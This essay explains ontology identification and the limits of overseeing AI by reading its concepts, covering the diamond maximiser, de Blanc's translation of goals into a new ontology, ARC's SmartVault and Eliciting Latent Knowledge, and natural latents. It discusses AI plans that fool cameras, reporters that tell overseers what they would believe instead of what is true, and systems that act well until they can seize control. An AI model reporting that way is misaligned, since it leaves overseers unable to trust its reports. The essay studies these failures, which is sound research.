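# Could AI build better scientific concepts than people, and could people still oversee it?

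## What an ontology is, and what makes one useful

An ontology is the set of kinds of objects, properties and relations that a person or system uses to model the world. A chemist's ontology contains atoms, bonds and acids, and a weather forecaster's contains fronts, humidity and wind. The word comes from philosophy, where, as Pärnpuu notes in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), it means the study of the nature of reality. Computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality. In this sense, two systems can have different ontologies of the same world, and a system can replace its ontology as it learns.

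For most of the history of science, people supplied the ontology. Physicists settled on mass and charge, biologists settled on gene and species, and computers calculated with those concepts. Machine-learning systems form many of their own internal variables during training. Some of these systems are specialised science models, which developers train for one domain, such as predicting protein structures. Others are general models, such as large language models, which learn from broad data and work across many domains. If such systems came to describe nature in better terms than scientists do, science would gain, but people who supervise them by reading their reasoning might no longer be able to follow it.

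An ontology is a set of concepts, and each concept is a way of sorting or measuring cases, such as "acid" or "temperature". A human-readable concept is one that people already have a word for and can apply and check. A world model is the part of a system that represents how the world works and predicts what will happen. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a machine that builds a causal model of its universe from data and uses it to reason about the probable outcomes of its available actions. Much of a world model consists of latent variables. These are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that no one observes directly, such as an infection that a doctor infers from a fever and a blood count.

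### A litre of air

A litre of air at 20 °C and ordinary atmospheric pressure holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Listing every molecule's position and velocity would take six numbers per molecule, or about 1.5 × 10²³ in all, even ignoring the molecules' rotation. At eight bytes a number, the list would fill about a trillion one-terabyte drives. We can also describe the same air with three numbers: its volume V, its temperature T (in kelvins, counted from absolute zero) and the amount of gas n. The litre weighs about 1.2 grams, so n is about 0.042 moles, where a mole is roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules. The ideal gas law, P = nRT/V, where R is a constant, then gives a pressure of about 101,000 pascals, which is atmospheric pressure.

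So few numbers are enough because of how gases happen to behave. *Probability, Entropy, and Gibbs' Paradox(es)* gives the first postulate of thermodynamics as the claim that there are equilibrium states which a small number of extensive variables characterise uniquely. Extensive variables, such as volume and amount, double when the system doubles. The postulate applies to a gas only once it has settled down, and three numbers are too few to describe gas rushing out of an open valve.

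A useful ontology lets its user predict, explain or control a lot with few variables and little computation. The list of molecules should do better than the three variables on predictive accuracy, since anything that follows from the variables also follows in principle from the list. But the list has 23 orders of magnitude more variables, and following every collision is infeasible, while the gas law takes two multiplications and a division. A fourth test is whether predictions hold when somebody intervenes instead of just watching. The gas law passes this test, since slowly pushing in a piston at constant temperature until the volume halves doubles the pressure, and heating the sealed litre by 20 degrees raises it by about 7 per cent. A barometer's needle also moves with the pressure in an open jar beside it, but moving the needle by hand does not change the pressure in the jar. The last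 test is transfer to new cases, which the gas law also passes because it holds for helium in a balloon about as well as for air in a bottle.

The ideal gas law does not hold everywhere. At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, a cube of air ten nanometres on a side contains about 25 molecules on average, with a typical fluctuation of five either way, so a pressure calculated from averages is a poor guide to what happens at the cube's walls from moment to moment. At 500 atmospheres the law is off by around 30 per cent, because the molecules take up room and act on one another. An ontology that includes molecules can explain both failures. That ontology and one of bulk quantities such as pressure are each better for some tasks, so a claim that one set of concepts is better than another means little unless we specify what the concepts are for and how much computation is available.

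The purpose can even determine how many kinds of thing there are. Tseng and Caticha (2001), in *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, argue that a system has many entropies rather than one (entropy being, roughly, a measure of how many molecular arrangements fit a given description), and that whether to treat particles as distinguishable depends on the resolution of the experiment. Suppose a partition divides a box between two sorts of argon that no instrument can tell apart. Removing the partition changes nothing for any practical purpose. Then a chemist finds a solvent that dissolves only one of the sorts. Now the mixing counts as a loss, because separating the two again takes work. The gas has not changed, but the distinction has become worth making because somebody can use it.

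### The diamond maximiser

People use ontologies to state goals as well as to make predictions, and a goal can fail when the ontology it is stated in changes. The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), he asked how to specify a program that, given vast computing power, would create as much diamond as it physically could. He chose diamond because the goal seems precise. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (bonded by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The goal doesn't require a definition of happiness, so if the task is still hard, the complexity of human values cannot be the whole explanation.

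Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the reference site that Yudkowsky started, works through the case with programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. Their AI's world model represents a carbon atom as a basic token, the integer 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The AI's goal is to make diamond, which it measures by counting the 6s that have exactly four other 6s on their lists. Then the AI discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons and may have no 6-tokens at all, so the count is zero whatever the AI does. Soares says the AI is then indifferent between all the outcomes that its best theory allows, and its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. If the programmers had restricted the AI to atomic theories, it would try to make diamond in an imagined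 universe outside our own. This is because, according to Arbital, the simplest atomic explanation of a quantum experiment is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics.

A human chemist would readily define carbon as any atom with six protons in its nucleus. Yudkowsky defines it the same way, allowing any number of neutrons, but he knew nuclear physics. The programmers in the story did not, so they could not have written that definition, and no one today can write one that allows for whatever may lie beneath quarks. Using this definition also means deciding that carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and nothing in a goal written before nuclear physics determines whether it counts.

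Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of an AI's model of the world correspond to people's concepts. Programmers might fail to identify diamonds, for example, because they don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or because they don't know where the AI's model represents them. Arbital calls these problems "unknown substrate" and "unknown representation", and expects the second to cause trouble first. If an AI found a more efficient way to store what it knows about diamonds, programmers who had located "diamond" by inspecting its model would have to inspect it again, even though the AI had learned no new physics. A realistic system would also keep several levels of description at once, with wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. According to Arbital, nobody had yet proposed a formalism for reasoning with such multi-level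 models.

Commenters on the page argue that the problem is an artefact of the toy example, which tempts people to write the definition of diamond directly into a fixed model. A system that learned what a word refers to from its observations could presumably relearn it the same way under new physics. This seems right about hard-coding. Soares himself suggests that a system might reinterpret its old training data using its better model, though he thinks the approach needs new ideas before anyone can formalise it. Relearning does not help the overseer much, because they still have to check that what the system now treats as diamond is diamond.

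### Translating a goal into a new ontology

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) stated the problem mathematically before the diamond example was introduced. An agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its old ontology, O₀, with a new one, O₁, in which its original goal may have no defined meaning. The goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to every state in O₀. The paper proposes constructing a map φ from each state in O₁ to a state in O₀, or to a probability distribution over states in O₀. The agent then scores a new state by translating it into the old ontology and looking up the old score, which is the composite function U∘φ. The map runs from new to old because U is defined on the old states.

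To find φ, de Blanc treats each ontology as a machine with a finite number of hidden states, which are latent variables in the sense above. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action x, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. A good translation lets either machine simulate the other. To simulate the new model with the old one, φ translates a state of the new model into the old one, the action is taken there, and a second map, φ⁻¹, translates the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the sensor predictions should also agree. Each mismatch is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and a search program looks for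 the pair of maps that minimizes the total.

In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four places and wants to be at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs with random starting points matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second and fourth places to the old second and third, and the middle place to either of those two with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal gives a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, which is what we would want.

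de Blanc also observes that a trip from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. For the middle place this is generous: translated into the old ontology and back, it returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and otherwise lands almost always on one of its neighbours. The old ontology has no room for the distinction. Here that does no harm, because the goal concerns the ends. The paper is frank about its limits, too. The method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and becomes intractable for large ones. It also needs both ontologies laid out as tables of states, and a trained neural network does not come with such a table.

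### Better concepts, and findable ones

This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether an AI's concepts would be better than people's, by tests like those for the litre of air. The second is whether people could find their own concepts among the AI's.

The theory of moving particles predicts far more than the everyday notion of warmth, and it still includes heat, as disordered kinetic energy. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* uses this example to argue that someone who valued warmth should keep valuing it under the new description. The case is easy because there is a bridge law, a statement that links a term in one theory to a term in the other. For a gas, the average energy of a molecule's movement through space is 3/2 kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Pärnpuu therefore puts the molecular theory of heat among the simplest cases of the problem.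 Someone who had thought of the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing would have more trouble, because the better theory separates them.

But the two questions can have different answers. Suppose a system learns to predict the pressure in sealed containers using two variables, the volume V and the product nT, which is roughly proportional to the thermal energy of the gas. It predicts pressure exactly as well as the textbook law does, with one variable fewer, so its ontology is better for this task. But it doesn't represent temperature separately. A litre of air at 20 °C and a litre with half as much air at 313 °C have the same nT and the same pressure, so the system represents them identically, although the hotter one could scorch paper. People couldn't recover the difference by inspecting the system, however skilled they were, because the system never stored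 it. The reverse is true of a program that stores volume, temperature and amount under those names and applies the textbook law. People can see every concept it uses, but those concepts are no better than the ones they already had.

A system can also have a concept that people cannot locate. Pärnpuu considers AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that predicts its inputs with arbitrary computer programs, and imagines it maximising diamonds very well. Its success would suggest that it has some category of diamond, but it is unclear where that category is in the strings of ones and zeros. Better tools for reading such systems might reveal it, but they would not help with temperature in the pressure predictor, which would need a different training task to learn that concept.

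Oversight by reading concepts means that people inspect the terms in which an AI reasons and use them to judge its plans. How well this can work depends on the answers to both questions. If an AI's concepts are no better than people's, overseers lose little by insisting on human-readable ones, as some proposals for safer AI would require. If the AI's concepts are better, insisting on human-readable ones makes its predictions worse, which gives developers a reason not to do it. Overseers must then find the few human concepts that bear on their decision among others they may not understand. In the SmartVault thought experiment, where an AI guards a diamond that its owners see only on camera, one such concept is whether the diamond is still in the vault. If those concepts are missing or nobody can find them, reading the rest will not make up for it, just as someone who watches only V and nT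 cannot learn whether the container is hot enough to burn whoever picks it up.

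## The view that AI will learn better concepts that people cannot follow

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, has argued that training could give an AI a model of the world that predicts better than any model people could build with the same resources, and that at the same time the concepts people care about could be buried in that model or missing from it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asked how people could still get a true answer to a plain question about what such an AI is doing. The note announcing that work, *ARC's first technical report*, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

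Their example requires less than the diamond maximiser did, because a vault owner only wants to know whether her diamond is still on its pedestal.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, motors and other devices that can act on an intruder). The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but she doesn't know how to use the actuators to stop a clever burglar, so an AI does it for her. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next if the vault carried them out. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would rate highly.

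Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. But a plan that locks the burglar out and a plan that ends with a picture of the diamond taped over the lens can produce the same video, so a search based on those judgments won't favor the plan that protects the diamond. Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favor having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on them, because a more capable AI could find plans that fool more sensors, and the owner would have to keep adding cameras as the AI improved.

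Yet if the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the burglar has taken it, some part of its calculation must represent the picture over the lens. Otherwise it would have forecast an empty pedestal. This information is the "latent knowledge" of the report's title. To extract it, the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner asks whether the diamond is in the room and rejects any plan for which the answer is no. She doesn't need to understand how the theft would have worked.

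To train the reporter, the developers need questions whose answers they already know. The obvious approach is to have a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and label it correctly. They then hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from "burglar enters" to "alarm sounds" means that the alarm depends on the burglar. For each variable, the net gives the probability of each value, given the values of the variables that point to it. Inference means using the net to calculate the probabilities of some variables from the observed values of others. The predictor takes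 the first part of the video and the actions as given, and infers everything else, including the rest of the video. The human watches the whole video and uses her own net to infer where the diamond is.

The developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts what the predictor has already inferred into the human's variables. For example, the predictor may have a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the burglar's bag" and "out of the country". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports the human's value that covers that point.

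Training could instead produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from them. The two reporters behave as follows:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
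| A burglar tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Crooked photograph | No | No |
| A burglar tampers in a way no person could detect | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include only cases like those in the top three rows, because people could not label the bottom one correctly. The reporters therefore get the same score in training, but they give different answers in cases like the bottom one, where the owner needs help.

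The direct translator and the human simulator can give very different answers. Suppose the predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that a plan swaps the diamond for a fake that looks identical on camera. The direct translator then puts the chance that the real diamond is in the room at 10 per cent. The video would look the same either way, so a person who thinks such swaps happen once in a thousand plans still puts the chance at 99.9 per cent, and so does the human simulator.

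If people make mistakes in their labels, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes. But even with perfect labels, nobody knows which of the two gradient descent would produce. (Gradient descent is the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts their parameters in many small steps to reduce their errors.) If it produces the human simulator, the search for good plans again rewards plans that fool people.

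### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues then take both sides of a game. As the "builder", they propose a way of training the reporter, and as the "breaker", they describe a world in which that method would fail. The breaker's case can be unlikely, but it has to be coherent. In it, the reporter must also say something plainly false about a matter as concrete as a missing diamond, even though the AI knows enough to give a better answer.

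The builder starts by asking a trusted person to operate the vault, try to fool a group of observers, and then label what really happened. For example, the camera might have a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. The observers think to check only for numbers 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that all is well. A reporter that simulates these observers gets the wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gets it right.

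The breaker replies with a more diligent simulator, which checks for all hundred flaws. It still reasons entirely with human concepts, but as well as it can with the information it has. This simulator misses the operator's trick only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so training still can't separate the two. They give different answers once the AI finds an attack that no person could have thought of. The report's example is a fact about transistors that lets someone corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look innocuous to people.

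If the trouble is that people don't know enough about transistors, AI could help them learn. Researchers have proposed ways to train AI assistants for this, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposing answers before a human judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks hard questions into parts people can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that honest assistants help people do science much faster than they could alone. The operator could then plan and label attacks that exploit the new science. They answer this proposal under the heading "gradient descent is more efficient than science".

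### Whether explaining costs more than predicting

Gradient descent keeps any change to a model that improves its predictions, whereas scientists, even with AI assistants, change their picture of the world through steps they understand, such as arguments and experiments. Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. They find it very plausible that it would take significantly more resources to train a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does than to train a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In that case, the best way to predict biology might be to train large networks about which people would understand little except that their predictions were good.

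This counterexample depends on limited resources. The report counts a method as a solution only if it takes just slightly more computation than training the same AI without safeguards. Ideally, the extra computation should also grow more slowly than the computation used for the AI itself. With unlimited resources, people could in principle do enough science to catch up with the predictor. So the argument holds only if explaining some relevant knowledge takes far more resources than acquiring it by gradient descent, and overseers are unable or unwilling to provide the extra resources.

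The report doesn't measure how much effort explaining would take. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that someone could defeat the counterexample by arguing convincingly that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but they don't see how to make that argument. The AlphaFold comparison makes a gap between the two plausible for proteins, but it is a thought experiment about future models.

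In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had come back to run ARC, argues that people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a calculation, from the way simulated billiard balls spread over a table to how often random numbers are prime. Neural networks are an exception so far. Anyone can give GPT-5.6, a large language model from OpenAI, a batch of random maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works. ARC is betting that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding that behaviour through training, in which case gradient descent could find the explanations too. Christiano puts the chance that this is true below 50%.

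The comparison has shifted since 2021. The AlphaFold example is about how hard it is to explain proteins, while the bet is about how hard it is to explain a network. Winning the bet wouldn't necessarily help people understand either. The Alignment Research Center's explanations are supposed to be in a formal language, and according to its November 2025 progress update, *Competing with sampling*, they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate, for example, how often the network will do something catastrophic. That might make an AI much safer, but it wouldn't teach anyone the AI's concepts, so it wouldn't help a scientist understand why a protein folds.

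The other half of the assumption is about money and competition. If training the vault's AI costs $100 million and explaining what it has learned costs ten times as much, an owner with a valuable enough diamond might pay the full $1.1 billion. But a rival who skipped the explanation could sell an equally capable system for a fraction of the price. Christiano and colleagues want to remove this incentive, so they set a tight budget. If governments required explanations from every developer, the budget would be looser, and the counterexample would apply only to knowledge too expensive to explain even under those rules. Overseers might also save money by paying only for explanations relevant to the diamond, but they don't know in advance whether the next attack will exploit transistors, optics or the habits of the guards.

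So the assumption seems reasonable for an AI with broad knowledge in a competitive market, although nobody has shown that it holds in that case. It is weaker for a narrow system in a field where developers can wait.

### When "diamond" drops out of the model

If gradient descent is better than science at finding models, people could try using it to improve their own models. Imitative generalisation is a speculative proposal for doing this. People would train a model to predict what a person, with AI assistants, would forecast after adopting a given change to the human's Bayes net. They would then search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable. Ideally, the person would gain an excellent theory of transistors while "diamond" and "burglar" kept their old meanings, and could then label attacks that ordinary science would not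 have uncovered in time.

The breaker turns the argument to ontology by answering that the best Bayes net might contain no such variables. It could predict the video very well without anything that corresponds to a diamond, and the person using it could then label only the video itself. Or the net might keep a variable called "diamond" but change what it stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

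Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch between an AI's ontology and ours. In a lower-level mismatch, the AI might use atoms to describe what people describe as solid objects and fluids, or vibrating strings where people use today's particle physics. People usually imagine this kind of mismatch, and it appears in the diamond maximiser story, but Christiano and colleagues don't consider it very likely. If it happened, they think science would be unusually well suited to dealing with it, because scientists could keep track of how the new structures make up the old ones.

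An AI's concepts could also be higher-level than people's. It might forecast politics decades ahead using principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Such a forecast would leave out things an overseer might ask about, such as whether a policy would make people miserable.

They worry by far the most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither smaller nor larger than ours and might not look like concepts at all. The AI might mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason from a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. Their evidence is that researchers who look inside large language models find some structures they recognise and many they don't. They acknowledge that this could mean either that the models mostly use human concepts nobody has located yet, or that the models do some of their thinking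 in alien ways that have no short explanation.

A messy model might not have better concepts by the tests that the ideal gas law passes. It could predict more accurately than people while using far more variables, and scientists might gain little from adopting it. But ARC's argument doesn't require elegant concepts. For the SmartVault to be dangerous, the AI only has to predict well using knowledge that people lack.

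The argument doesn't strictly require a mismatch between the AI's concepts and people's. Even if the predictor had a single variable for whether the diamond is in the room, the human simulator would still fit the training data. But the honest translator would then be very simple, and developers could find it by favouring simple reporters. A mismatch makes the translator more complex, so this method might not find it.

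Christiano and colleagues give a hopeful reply to their own counterexample. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe handed us the code. Working out the universe's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code running in front of us, we might match its parts to familiar things within a few years. The correct match might "click into place" once we had it. Recognising a good translation could therefore be much easier than discovering the theory it translates from.

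For many kinds of problem, people can plausibly recognise a correct answer that they could not have found. A person who could never have broken a cipher can usually tell that a decrypted letter makes sense. But a false decryption of a long letter rarely reads well, whereas the human simulator always gives answers that people find convincing. People would therefore have to judge the answers by how they connect to the predictor's workings, and Christiano and colleagues say they want an account of how people would recognise the correct match in any Bayes net they might face. Without that account, the search for a reporter still has no way to rule out the human simulator.

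### Penalising the human simulator

Labels alone can't separate the two reporters, so developers could choose between them by how they work. Training would then minimise L + λC, where L is the reporter's error on the labelled questions, C is a penalty based on how the reporter works, and λ is the weight given to that penalty. Both reporters have the same L, so training would select the one with the lower C.

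Penalising complexity favours the translator over the human simulator only if the translator is simpler. That seems likely at first, because the human simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person thinks, while the translator only needs to specify where a few human concepts are in the predictor. But the translator may have to grow as the predictor does, while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as fields, the translator has to build atoms out of fields, molecules out of atoms and objects out of molecules before it can describe people in a room. In the worst case, the translator becomes more complicated than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't realistic and that the growth can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they think other mismatches between the predictor's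 concepts and human ones could have the same effect.

Penalising computation time exploits a different advantage of the translator, which looks up the answer, while the human simulator has to reason through the human's Bayes net to answer even one question. Again, a large enough predictor can reverse this. If imitating a person takes a trillion steps and the translator has to examine 1 per cent of the predictor's variables, at one step each, the translator is ten times faster when there are 10 trillion variables and ten times slower when there are 1,000 trillion.

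This counterexample is less decisive than the one about complexity, as the report acknowledges. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences, while the simulator has to start from scratch on problems that could be extremely hard. If the training questions were hard enough for the simulator, the honest translator could still need less computation. But nobody has shown how to write such questions. An encrypted message wouldn't work, for example, because both reporters might fail to decipher it. The penalty fails in the worst case because the training set might contain only inference problems that are easy for the simulator.

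The report describes more elaborate penalties, including one based on timing. The predictor works out events before it works out the video, so developers could penalise a reporter for reading values that the predictor computes late. This should favour the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the burglar took the diamond, over the simulator, which must wait to learn what a person would see. The penalty can fail if the burglar rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if he is sure that nobody will find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though he may still take it. A reporter that answers as soon as either the truth or the human's belief is settled would finish earlier than the translator, so the penalty would favour it, but it would say the diamond is safe even if the burglar then takes it.

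Another idea is to compare a reporter's answers across many situations. If two plans are almost identical and the reporter describes tampering only in the one where a person could see it, its answers are suspicious. Christiano and colleagues argue that a bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent, but they call this argument far from watertight.

They also think that de Blanc's method, which looks for maps that let two models simulate each other, is vulnerable to a similar problem. If someone has rigged the sensors so that everything looks normal, mapping that state to the human's "everything is normal" exactly matches what the human expects to see next, so the method favours the translation that hides the theft.

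The penalties may still be useful. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters, with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. Not every reporter would have to be honest, as long as at least one flagged each problem and nobody had trained the reporters to raise false alarms.

### How far the argument reaches

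The rules of the game allow the breaker to win with a single coherent story, however improbable. So the argument shows only that an AI could have useful knowledge that these methods would fail to bring out, not that any actual AI does or probably will. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could stop working soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. That is a good reason to look for a method that works in every case, but a method that fails in some imaginable case might still work on the AI we actually build. They accept that the simplest approach, training on easy questions, might be enough in practice.

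They also could not say whether ontology identification makes up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. Much of the rest comes from predictors that do more than apply a fixed model of the world, for instance by learning new models or pursuing goals while they run. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

Another objection applies to the whole idea of an automatic solution. Suppose a method could turn a set of easy, correctly labelled cases into a reporter that never answers "yes" wrongly and gets at least one case right outside the set. Its new answers are reliable, so we can add them to the set and run the method again. If it always gains at least one case, the process can stop only when the set includes every possible case. A small collection of simple examples would then determine the answer to every question about diamonds,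 including bizarre ones for which people would have to extend their concepts.

How people extend a concept to new cases depends on what they want it for. If surgery turned a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules, its organs would look healthy, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. The same change to a diamond wouldn't matter to its owner. A system that knew only ordinary examples of healthy dogs and safe diamonds couldn't learn that the change is fatal in one case and harmless in the other. According to the objection, the method is therefore impossible, because its answers would depend on values missing from its data.

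This objection works against a method that promises unlimited generalisation with no errors, but few people would expect that of a reporter. A process can gain a case every round and still make little progress, for example if each new case is the same scene with the clock one second later. Small errors also add up. If each round has a 99 per cent chance of adding no false labels, the chance of getting through a hundred rounds without one is about 37 per cent. More importantly, the vault's owner doesn't need an answer for every case. A reporter could answer "unclear" for a diamond ground to dust, and the owner could choose only plans for which the answer is plainly yes. ARC limits its problem to unambiguous questions. Nobody has turned the objection into a proof, and even if someone did, people could still study a model piece by piece and find their concepts in it themselves.

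Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022. In January and February of that year, soon after the report appeared, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a competition that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. ARC's work has since moved somewhat away from the SmartVault example. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes the original problem as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models, and reports that ARC now organises its research around what it calls the matching sampling principle.

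According to this principle, it should be possible to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights, at least as well as by running it on a sample of inputs. Sampling can easily miss a rare disaster, such as a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to seize control. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal view from a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into them, and the researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying that structure.

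The part of ARC's programme closest to the SmartVault aims to detect when a result looks good for the wrong reasons, as a video does when someone has rigged the camera. Christiano says that this work is mostly on hold and that nobody has yet stated the problem as a precise conjecture. He also considers the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good to be a real technical problem, but says ARC has spent little time on it recently. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

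## The view that good concepts converge

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people will probably be able to find most of their own concepts in an AI's model of the world. He bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so different minds will arrive at the same ones. Suppose you want to predict the state of the air at one end of a sealed room from the air at the other. The temperature is very useful because it is the same at both ends, while the positions of individual molecules don't help because collisions scramble their effects long before they could reach the far end. This is a fact about air, so it should hold for a person, an AI or an alien.

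In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth writes that if the hypothesis is true, most human concepts could be translated faithfully into a powerful AI's concepts, and the translations wouldn't be extremely long. The messy mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues would then affect few of the concepts people care about.

Two models can make exactly the same predictions while working differently inside, an old difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Yet babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they had already singled out most of the things a word might refer to. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take this as a sign that minds converge in practice, and look for conditions that would guarantee it.

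### When one mind's concept determines another's

Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, study the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, perhaps detailed measurements of the air at each end of a room. They give the same probability to every combination of measurements, but they explain the measurements with different latent variables. The question is when Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew Bob's could work out Alice's.

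The answer depends on two conditions. A latent L satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know L:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

L then accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so someone who knows L learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. L satisfies redundancy if we could work it out from either part alone, so that L = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Temperature nearly does in a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the details of one chunk by examining another some distance away.

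The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines every latent that satisfies redundancy. The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Let L be a latent that satisfies mediation, and let R be a redundant latent, so R = f(X₁) = g(X₂). Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given L, f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. Let p be the probability, given L, that R has a particular value. The probability that f(X₁) and g(X₂) both have this value is p, because they are always equal, and also p × p, because they are independent given L. So p must be 0 or 1 for every value, which means that L determines R.

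A natural latent satisfies redundancy, so if Alice uses one, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it satisfies mediation: someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could also use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whichever latent Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they have the same concept under different names.

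### A thousand flips of a coin

Suppose Alice and Bob watch 1,000 flips of a coin that may be biased. The first 500 flips are X₁ and the other 500 are X₂. Alice's latent is the bias p, the coin's chance of landing heads. Once she knows p, the first half doesn't help predict the second, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because either half alone gives a close estimate of p. The share of heads in 500 flips has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/500), which is at most about 0.022. If p is 0.6, the first half might give 0.61 and the second 0.58.

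Bob keeps track of how the coin is bent and which machine stamped it, and doesn't think about its bias. Suppose his latent left open whether the chance of heads was 0.4 or 0.6. Then 300 heads in the first 500 flips would point strongly to 0.6, and he would expect about 300 more in the next 500. The first half would still help him predict the second, so his latent would not have made them independent. To make them independent, his latent has to determine the bias almost as precisely as 500 flips do, whatever else it contains.

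Wentworth and Lorell show that when the conditions hold only approximately, with mediation off by at most m bits and redundancy by at most r, the mediating latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Their example has two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and the redundant latent is whether the first batch came out mostly heads. The second batch usually settles this question, except when the coin is nearly fair, and on average leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Any latent that makes the batches independent must therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits. With batches of 500 flips, the average uncertainty rises to about 0.08 bits and the limit to about 0.16.

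The result depends on how we divide the flips. A single flip gives almost no information about the bias, so if each flip counts as a separate part of the world, redundancy fails badly. The theorem gives Alice and Bob a useful guarantee only if they agree on how to divide what they see.

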